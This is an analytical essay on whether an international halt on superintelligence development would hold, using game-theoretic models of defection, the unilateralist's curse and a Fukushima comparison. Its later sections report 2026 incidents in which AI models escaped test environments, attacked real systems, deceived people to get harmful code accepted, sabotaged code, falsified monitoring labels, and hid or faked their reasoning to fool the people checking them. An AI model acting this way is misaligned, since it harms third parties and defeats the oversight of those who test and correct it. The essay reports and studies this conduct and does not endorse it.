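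Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries perceive the costs and benefits alike, and they list differing perceptions as a possible extension. Suppose one country puts the cost at 1 and the other puts it at 2. The first accelerates, so both will incur the cost whatever the second does. The second can still gain 1.6 by accelerating, so it accelerates too, and would do so even if it put the cost at 200. A country that fears a higher cost is more willing to hold back when its rival might do the same, but not when its rival is sure to accelerate.

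The two models therefore differ on whether a frightened state would pause alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, its restraint reduces the risk, so it pauses if it is frightened enough. In the RAND model, its restraint achieves nothing once the other state has accelerated, so a single doubter sets off a full race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger, which would change the result. It probably would, since two hurried projects offer more chances for a serious mistake than one. If so, the RAND model overstates how readily a frightened state would follow a doubter. Other models are bleaker still. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a state races.

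### The size of the prize

A halt can also fail because one member expects more from winning than the others do. In the first model, halving the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.5 lowers the cooperation threshold from 0.76 to −0.12. A negative threshold means a state would keep a mutual pause even if it thought catastrophe was no worse than total defeat. The doubting state with a *C* of 0.5, which broke the halt when the winner took everything, would keep the halt if it estimated the winner's advantage at 0.85 or less.

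The prize has even more influence in a calculation by Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the scheme for enforcing agreements through AI chips mentioned earlier. They give the continuing agreement a value of 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. A state then has no reason to defect as long as

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning after defecting first < 1.

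Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. Defection is then rational only if the first defector has at least a 74% chance of winning, or odds of about 3 to 1. They think quick detection could make such odds very unlikely, because the other side would start racing too before the defector had built much of a lead.

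If a government values winning at 1.5 times the agreement and sees a 10% risk, it needs a 74% chance of winning for breaking the halt to be rational. If it sees no risk, it needs a 67% chance. If it still sees a 10% risk but thinks winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, it needs a 56% chance. Aarne and Petrie chose the 1.5 figure as a compromise. They say that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. At 10, with the same 10% risk, an 11% chance of winning would be enough.

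Danger has little effect here because catastrophe is assumed to be no worse than defeat. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is probably unrealistic, since a state would presumably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. In their formula, a state that sees a high enough risk never defects, however good its chances of winning. (They give the cut-off as 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67% in their example, but the inequality above gives 1 minus that figure, or 33%.) They justify the 10% minimum partly by saying that states would not make an agreement if everyone thought the risk was low. That reasoning works for a group with a shared view, but it leaves out a member that signs and later changes its mind.

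Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show the same effect with simple scores. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing see, in which each country scores 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They first lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the danger. Each country still does better by racing, since it scores 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races. They then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. A country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. They warn against reading much into the particular numbers. The danger would have had more effect if they had also lowered the lone racer's score to account for it.

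They doubt the prize because a small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival whose AI is only slightly weaker. Spies could also steal the leading model, and a rival that feared subjugation could sabotage or bomb the data centres. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. Even a country with an enormous economic lead could therefore not safely invade a nuclear rival.

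The main objection is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead would become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the AI, and then nobody would have the advantage. They admit that none of this is conclusive.

Katzke and Futerman point out to those who favour racing that the prize and the danger both grow with the power of the technology. A sceptic who expects AI to be neither very dangerous nor very useful in war may have little reason to break a halt. But the sceptic must expect the prize to be quite small. In the first model, a state with a *C* of 1.5 that sees a 3% risk will keep a mutual pause only if it puts the winner's advantage at 0.28 or less.

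The worst partner in a halt is a government that sees a benefit in winning the AI race but doesn't believe AI is dangerous. In September, Trump said that whoever wins with AI wins and that the threat to humanity is a hoax. If he meant both statements, his government fits this description.

Some evidence suggests that officials would reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six crisis exercises in which participants advised a fictional American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were prepared to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding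 with Beijing. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The exercises cannot show that these beliefs caused the advice, since people who already distrusted China may have been more willing to play down the danger. They also involved only the American side.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government could therefore race for an advantage that does not exist.

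### Later moves and other players

In a one-shot game, a defector cannot reconsider after seeing its rival's response. In a real halt, it would have to expect a response, which might restrain the doubter with a *C* of 0.5. That doubter would gain 0.03 by racing alone but lose 0.15 if its partner raced too, so it should stay in the halt if it expects its partner to find out and catch up in time.

Whether the partner would respond to cheating depends on how much it fears the danger itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a halt between a leading and a following country. In the model, a government that discovers cheating restarts its own programme only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk. A partner with a *C* of 1.5 would restart, but one with a *C* of 3 would stay paused, and a doubter who knew this could cheat without starting a race. A very frightened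 government may therefore be worse at deterring a sceptic than a moderately worried one.

The time available to respond to cheating also shrinks as a halt continues. In Gan's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. Both countries keep adding computing power during the halt, so after two years a secret programme would need less than six months to catch up. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the warning time gets shorter, and after about 19 months the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the halt's benefit to one of the countries. A member that sees less danger gains less from the halt and would presumably reach that point sooner.

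Repeated interaction can also help prevent defection. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round and each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. If both expect AGI to take a long time and earn more in the meantime from steady development than from a mutual race, they can keep to the baseline even where a single round would have been a prisoner's dilemma. This may not carry over to a halt. Countries at the baseline continue to develop and sell better AI, while members of a halt would give up much of that income, and for longer if AGI was far away.

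Disagreement is more dangerous when a halt has more members. If each member had an independent 10% chance of becoming a sceptic, the chance of at least one sceptic would be 19% with two members, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Governments influence one another, so their views are not independent. A sceptic without the chips to build superintelligence could also do little harm alone. But the unilateralist's curse described by Rendall and colleagues would apply among governments that could build it.

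All of these models also assume that racing is equally dangerous whichever state does it. A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further incentive to build first (the saviour premium), even if it takes the danger entirely seriously.

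## Why would someone who fears misaligned AI build it anyway?

An actor can believe that misaligned AI might kill everyone and still want to build superintelligence first, if it thinks that somebody will build it anyway and that its own methods are safer than theirs. It shares its partners' view of how bad a catastrophe would be but disagrees with them about who could avoid one. If it breaks a halt for that reason, its defection is belief-driven.

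### The saviour premium

The finance researcher David Tan quantifies this motive in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states compete to deploy AGI, which costs *I* to build. An aligned AGI is worth *V* to the state that deploys it first, while a misaligned one ruins both states, a loss of *D* for each. Each state estimates the chance that its own AGI would be aligned, *p*<sub>self</sub>, and the chance that its rival's would be, *p*<sub>rival</sub>.

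A state that deploys first expects *p*<sub>self</sub> × *V* − (1 − *p*<sub>self</sub>) × *D* − *I*. If its rival deploys first, the state wins nothing and expects −(1 − *p*<sub>rival</sub>) × *D*. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives:

Gain from deploying first = *p*<sub>self</sub> × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*p*<sub>self</sub> − *p*<sub>rival</sub>)

The last term is the saviour premium. If a state thinks both sides are equally safe, the term is zero and *D* drops out, which is why Tan finds that shared ruin does not deter a race. If the state thinks it is safer than its rival, *D* becomes a reason to hurry.

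Suppose *I* is 1 and a state gives itself a 90% chance of success at alignment. If it gives its rival the same chance, it deploys once AGI is worth more than 1.11. If it gives its rival only 70% and *D* is 3, the premium is 0.6 and the trigger falls to 0.44. If *D* is 10 instead, the premium is 2 and the trigger falls below zero. The state would then deploy even an AGI worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

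Tan compares deploying AGI first with deploying it second. A halt adds a third possibility, that nobody deploys. Suppose that if the state waits, its rival may or may not deploy, and that the state scores 0 if nobody does. The table shows how valuable AGI must then be for the state to deploy.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Trigger when *D* = 3 | Trigger when *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
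| None | 1.44 | 2.22 |
| One in three | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| One in two | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Certain | 0.44 | Below 0 |

The state estimates a 10% risk of ruin if it deploys and a 30% risk if its rival does. By those estimates, deploying reduces the danger only if the rival is more than one-third likely to deploy. Greater fear makes the state more patient below that threshold and more hurried above it. A government that fears AI but believes it would deploy more safely than its rival could therefore be an excellent partner in a halt it trusts and one of the first to leave a halt it expects to fail.

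The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice like this in 1939. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he realised uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery a threat to mankind. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat that led him to help start a project he feared.

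Sharing the prize, one of Tan's remedies for a race, may not restrain such an actor. If two equally confident states agree to split *V* evenly, neither gains by going first. But when *D* is 10, the state in the example would still want to deploy before its rival, however little AGI was worth, because it aims to prevent ruin. Sharing would work much better when *D* is 3, raising the state's trigger from 0.44 to 4.

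### Two rivals who each think themselves safer

A state's confidence in its methods may be justified. Tan suggests that rivals who invest different amounts in safety research would have different chances of success. But if two rivals each believe they are safer than the other, at least one is wrong.

Suppose each of two countries thinks it has a 90% chance of deploying AGI without ruin and the other has a 70% chance, when the true figure for both is 70%. If *D* is 3, each is ready to deploy first once AGI is worth 0.44. If they knew the true figure, they would wait until it was worth 1.43. Whichever deploys first believes its risk of ruin is 10%, when it is actually 30%.

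Secrecy makes this mistake easy. A government can learn in detail what its own engineers do about safety but sees little of what its rival's engineers do, so it may assume that precautions it hasn't seen don't exist.

A state that rushes to deploy because it thinks its AI is more likely to be aligned than a rival's can also lose that advantage by rushing. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. On that curve, a state that would reach a 90% chance after ten years reaches only 68% after five. If it deploys then to pre-empt a rival with a 70% chance, its AI is slightly more likely to be misaligned than the rival's.

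### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse applies even if none of the actors able to build superintelligence wants to win. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group whose members care only about the common good. Each judges separately whether a project would do more good than harm, and any of them can carry it out alone. Each is as likely to judge the project too harshly as too favourably. But it goes ahead if a single member overestimates it badly enough, so the group carries out too many harmful projects.

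If each of *N* actors independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is 5%, this is about 10% for two actors and 40% for ten. The most optimistic member of a group is the one that acts, and in a larger group that member's judgement tends to be further from the truth, even though the group's average judgement tends to be more accurate.

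The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. AI developers' errors probably are not, because they train their models in similar ways, use many of the same published tests and hire each other's staff. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance of a mistake would be 5%. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 23%. Chinese and American developers probably judge more independently of each other than two companies in San Francisco do, so the risk of a lone mistake may be greatest between China and the United States, the two countries whose cooperation matters most for a halt.

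Another danger is that the members of a halt could all rely on the same flawed test and mistakenly agree to end it. It is almost impossible for ten actors who judge a project independently to all be wrong in the same direction, but if they share a flawed test, they may all make the same error, leaving nobody to object.

The ten are also unlikely to all have the same 5% chance of error. If one of them had a 30% chance, perhaps because it badly needed the revenue, the chance of at least one mistake would rise from 40% to 56%.

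A careful actor can allow for the unilateralist's curse by asking how far to trust its own favourable estimate if everyone else has considered the project and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when all the actors are equally well informed and their errors are independent. In their example, an actor with one peer should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at 0.54 or more, where 1 is the typical size of an error. With three peers, the threshold rises to 1. They doubt that people can usually do such calculations, and suggest that an actor could also defer to a majority vote even if it still disagrees.

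### Why developers say they build

Several leaders of AI companies described the danger of AI in strong terms before or while building it. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go on without him.

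Anthropic has explained its reasoning most fully. In its 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety*, it argued that AI might begin to have an enormous impact within a decade and that there was enough evidence to justify serious preparation. It admitted that people who make such claims about their own work have almost always been wrong. Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company thinks it "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". Kouteiheika was unpersuaded, and thought the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology.

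Anthropic's argument assumes that powerful AI is "coming regardless". This is the bottom row of the table above, where the rival is certain to deploy, and a halt that worked would make the assumption false. The bet therefore gives Anthropic no reason to break a halt it trusts, and a company can build at the frontier while asking for a halt or slower progress without contradicting itself. OpenAI's *AI policy window* combines the two, promising more technical work on alignment and support for global standards on when development should slow or stop. But each company that enters the race because it expects others to build anyway gives those others more reason to expect the same.

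Tan attributes the choices of Amodei, Musk and Altman to the same belief in superior safety, but this explanation seems to fit Altman less well. According to Tan, Altman argues that democratic AGI led by the United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Someone who holds that view would fear even a perfectly aligned Chinese superintelligence, because it would do what Beijing wanted. Better evidence about Chinese safety methods would weaken the saviour premium but would not reduce this fear.

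Governments, not companies, would decide whether to keep to a halt. But a government that wants to know whether its country's alignment methods work has to rely heavily on the people who developed them, and those people may have joined their company because they thought its methods were the best.

### How well does alignment work?

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten faults to correct in small language models, including deception, power seeking and cheating to earn rewards. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. For every fault, their leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods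 also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers submitted one, and the agents took about six hours on average to do so. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

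In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine AI agents looked for ways to train a model without the correct answers. For about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap between their starting point and a model trained on those answers. A government that expected alignment to take decades of human work might reasonably shorten its estimate after reading these results.

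These experiments are less informative about superintelligence. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, partly because an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed where people have to judge the results. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results "early positive signals" and adds that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error.

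That gap matters because reinforcement learning is driving much of the progress in the strongest models and makes them better at cheating. In the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) explains that researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people checking it. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

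Other evidence from 2026 supports this. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July study in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

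Deceptive models would also make automated alignment research harder to trust. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI researchers could do a huge amount of work testing ways to check alignment, but that the situation is different if the AI doing the research may be scheming, or hiding aims of its own. Scher and colleagues warn that early human-level systems may not be able to solve the alignment problem quickly, and that more capable systems would have a better chance but are more dangerous to create.

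Both optimists and pessimists can therefore cite recent results. But the saviour premium depends on how much safer one developer is than another, and these results provide little evidence about that difference. The July study found misconduct in several developers' models, which is a reason to doubt a developer's belief that it is much safer than the others.

Developers can reduce the premium by sharing alignment methods that work. Anthropic released the software for its August experiment so that others could align their own models with it. In the earlier example with *D* at 10, suppose shared methods raised the rival's chance of success from 70% to 85%. The premium would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the trigger would rise from below zero to 0.56. The state would still deploy too readily, but it would no longer deploy a worthless AGI.

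### Ending a halt

A halt meant to last until AI is safe needs a way to decide when that is. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 and tens of thousands of people have signed, would lift a prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open in their draft treaty, but suggest an established consensus that the methods work, a record of solving alignment problems over several years, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

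Experts will not all become convinced at the same time. Suppose two members both set *D* at 10 and both believe that research follows Tan's curve, so that each year removes about a fifth of the remaining risk. One thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence would be misaligned, and the other thinks the chance is 10%. Another year of research is worth about 0.6 to the first but only 0.2 to the second. If both put the loss from waiting another year at 0.4, the first wants to continue the halt and the second wants to end it, although they agree about the size of the catastrophe and the pace of research.

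Under the MIRI draft, the convinced member would have to persuade the others or cheat. Changing the treaty would take consensus on the Executive Council, and other countries could only recommend changes. Withdrawal would not help, because the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters.

This arrangement makes the halt vulnerable to mistakes in both directions. The most pessimistic council member can block a lawful end to the halt, and the most optimistic member with enough chips can end it unlawfully. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one member's error is enough to block a good project. They find that a majority vote largely avoids both problems, but a council of two has a majority only when both members agree.

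Persuasion would also be difficult. Under a halt, researchers could test their methods only on permitted models, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear at levels of ability where a failure could not be undone. Experts would have to infer from weaker systems whether a method would work on superintelligence, and they are likely to disagree longest about this kind of inference. A member might also withhold its best evidence, because research on controlling powerful AI can help others build it.

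Bostrom and colleagues describe how, in 1974, a large group of American microbiologists stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming. But those scientists waited only months, and no government expected to dominate the world by resuming first.

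### When the confident member is right

The member that wants to leave may be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what we now consider progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most colleagues with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when an action is irreversible, as losing control of a superintelligence probably would be.

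People who die during a halt from diseases that AI could have cured are a permanent loss, though Tan describes the losses from delay as finite and recoverable. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. If the remaining risk of extinction is 10% and another year of research removes a fifth of it, waiting that year saves about 160 million lives on average, so the halt should continue. Once the remaining risk falls below about 4%, a further year loses more lives than it saves. (Counting future generations would favour a longer wait.) Concern for human life could therefore lead a member that puts the risk at 2% to leave the halt and one that puts it at 10% to stay.

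A member confident in its own safety methods has a stronger case for defecting if the halt is already failing. If its methods really are safer and a careless rival is about to build superintelligence, the member's restraint could make a catastrophe more likely. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to weigh the risk from a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

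If the halt is holding, a member that is confident in its alignment methods has time to keep arguing for them, and it should take seriously its failure to convince well-informed partners. But it may suspect their motives. A country that is behind in alignment research has reason to profess doubt about the leader's methods, because ending the halt would let the leader build first. The leader could then dismiss an honest warning as a delaying tactic.

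## Would a serious AI incident be read the same way everywhere?

A warning event, meaning a serious but survivable AI incident, might bring governments to a common view of the danger if argument cannot. It would give every member of a halt much the same facts at about the same time, but members could reasonably disagree about what those facts mean.

### How one event can push estimates apart

Suppose three states each see a 20% chance that alignment is very hard. An AI system then attacks outside computers during a test, and people stop it before it does serious harm. Each state asks how much likelier such an incident would be if alignment is very hard than if it isn't. The answer is a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the state multiplies its odds by this ratio. (A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.)

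| How the state explains the incident | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaves like this because alignment is hard | 5 | 1.25 | 56% |
| The testers were careless | 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| Containment worked, which is reassuring | 0.7 | 0.175 | 15% |

These differences could decide whether a halt survives. Suppose each state puts the risk of catastrophe from a race at 40% if alignment is very hard and 4% if it isn't, and estimates the overall risk at 11.2% before the incident. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the boost from racing fixed at 0.75, a state with a *C* of 1.5 keeps a mutual pause if it sees a risk of at least 10.6%, so all three states start inside the halt. After the incident, their estimates are about 24%, 12% and 9%. The third state's estimate is now below the threshold, so it wants to leave. The first is now so worried that it would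 pause even if its rival raced, so the third could race against it without provoking a response.

Further incidents would not necessarily bring the three states closer to agreement. If two more like it followed and each state kept its explanation, the estimates would move to 97%, 25% and 8%. In practice, the second state would probably find it harder each time to blame careless testers.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when people who follow Bayes' rule can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. This can happen if a third factor affects what the evidence means, but not if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis and people agree on how. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob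 thinks Jones is, so each becomes more confident in a different player.

With an AI incident, the third factor might be the quality of the test. Suppose states A and B agree that a careful test would produce the incident 25% of the time if alignment is very hard and 5% of the time if it isn't, and that a careless test would produce it 55% and 50% of the time, respectively. Before the incident, both think there is a 20% chance that alignment is very hard, but A thinks there is a 90% chance that the test is careful and B thinks there is a 10% chance. After the incident, A's estimate that alignment is very hard rises to 42% and B's to 22%. Even A moves less than the first state in the table, because the incident also raises A's estimate that the test was careless from 10% to 39%. If an inquiry then showed both states that the test had been careful, both would move to 56%.

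Plous's (1991) study of nuclear power, which Jern and colleagues discuss, is closer to the case of the reassured state. Supporters and opponents read the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while opponents took any breakdown as a sign that the plant was unsafe. Alternatively, the readers may simply have been biased.

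The philosophy paper *Rational Polarization* explains that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, your opinion today must match your best estimate of your future rational opinion, so you cannot rationally predict which way you will move. On this view, a government that finds a contained incident reassuring must be able to name another outcome that would alarm it, such as an uncontained incident. If it expects to be reassured whatever happens, it isn't learning from incidents. The paper itself rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational.

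### What developers and testers made of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI models from four American companies entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed theirs by September. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment, while testing errors had left Anthropic's and Meta's models connected to the internet.

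After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, and the company thought the models had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for part of the exercise.

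Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and called the conduct misaligned. Its researchers had re-run one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record, varying the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. Stronger hints that they were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown the same evidence without the earlier record were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

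The company therefore moved from roughly the second row of the table towards the first, mainly because it had analysed the same events more closely. But it still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign that the models had pursued their own goals or tried to evade oversight. A government could quote the report to support either alarm or calm.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, had a separate incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given models internet access and switched off their developers' safety filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceiving people to get harmful code accepted. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model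 took the other two.

AISI blamed both itself and the models. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. In others, the model misbehaved although it had the instructions it needed. AISI found that no harm resulted, which a reader less worried about AI risk could take as evidence that containment works. But AISI concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on alert people instead of a technical barrier.

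In August Anthropic responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By 23 October, when the company and the institute published parallel investigations, both were discussing it as a failure of alignment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in other developers' models and advised testers to treat such conduct as evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

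According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute still disagreed on one point, whether newer Claude models had behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test. If they had merely recognised the test, the results are weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. However, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

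Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an explanation closer to the second row of the table. He told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures, and that the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. He may be right about the cause of the damage, but better monitoring would have shown the testers what the models were doing without explaining why.

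### What governments made of them

The European Commission has treated the incidents as a question of legal compliance. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Commission can pursue such a case without deciding how hard alignment is.

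The U.S. administration treated AI incidents as a national security matter, and in September it proposed that the United States and China alert each other to any serious enough to threaten that security. Yet the president's "hoax" post came about ten days after the last of the summer's disclosures were in the news. An administration can want to be warned about a runaway hacking agent and still dismiss the idea that AI might take over.

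Beijing's interpretation is harder to establish. The warning in *Qiushi* about models breaking away from human constraint, presumably written with the year's events in mind, places the problem in the models rather than the tests. But one sentence in a Party journal is weak evidence of how the leadership explains the incidents.

The practical changes mostly concerned testing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and later added stricter rules for outside partners and monitors that can block a model's actions as it works. AISI now makes its staff justify internet access, is introducing live monitoring, and uses full simulations to check for this kind of attack before a model is released. People who blame careless testing and people who blame misalignment can both support these measures. Limits on how capable models may become would make sense mainly to people who blame misalignment,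 and no government imposed any.

### Germany, France and China after Fukushima

Governments diverged widely after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, which was much larger than anything AI caused in 2026. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Japanese plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

Germany's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors a few months before the Fukushima accident. Within days of the accident, it took the oldest ones offline. In June 2011 parliament voted to close them all by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. Chancellor Angela Merkel, a physicist by training, said Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear power because it happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan.

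France kept its 58 reactors. Its safety regulator found them safe enough to continue operating but said they needed expensive protection against extreme events. China suspended approvals for new plants, inspected the existing ones, and resumed approvals in October 2012 under stricter standards. It has since built more reactors than any other country. Both governments saw the accident as a reason to improve nuclear power rather than give it up, as Merkel's government did.

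Different estimates of the danger probably explain only part of the difference between German and French nuclear policy after the Fukushima accident. Nuclear power supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity and less than a quarter of Germany's, so closing the plants would have cost France far more. Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and an important state election was two weeks away at the time of the accident. Germany's own Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. Both countries took part in the same European safety review, but their policies still differed afterward.

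Those countries did not need to agree, because Germany could close its reactors whatever France did. Under an AI halt, a member that responded as France did, by improving safety and carrying on, would be defecting.

### Would a warning event slow a race?

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan doubts that every state would read a serious incident the same way. A warning event might convince states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but in his model a loss they all share cancels out of the decision. If each state thinks its own methods are safer than its rivals', a larger loss speeds up the race.

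Tan considers only a change in *D*, the loss from misaligned AI. An incident could also change a state's estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned. The table uses his formula, with building costs of 1, to show the value of AGI that would trigger deployment under each change.

| What the state concludes | *D* | Own chance of alignment | Rival's chance | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 3 | 80% | 80% | 1.25 |
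| Ruin would be worse | 10 | 80% | 80% | 1.25 |
| The rival is careless | 3 | 80% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Alignment is harder for everyone | 3 | 60% | 60% | 1.67 |

A state that blames its rival for an incident will resume AI development sooner than one that thinks its own developers could have the same problem. All four companies in the 2026 cases were American, so the Chinese government could easily conclude that American developers were careless and that this was one more reason not to let them win. Järviniemi and colleagues found that several developers' models behaved in similar ways, which is evidence against that conclusion. Similar results from Chinese models would be more persuasive in Beijing.

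Tan also assumes that the race is already under way. Greater fear makes a state more patient when it trusts its rival to wait, so a warning event could strengthen a halt that members trust, even if it would hasten the end of one they expect to fail.

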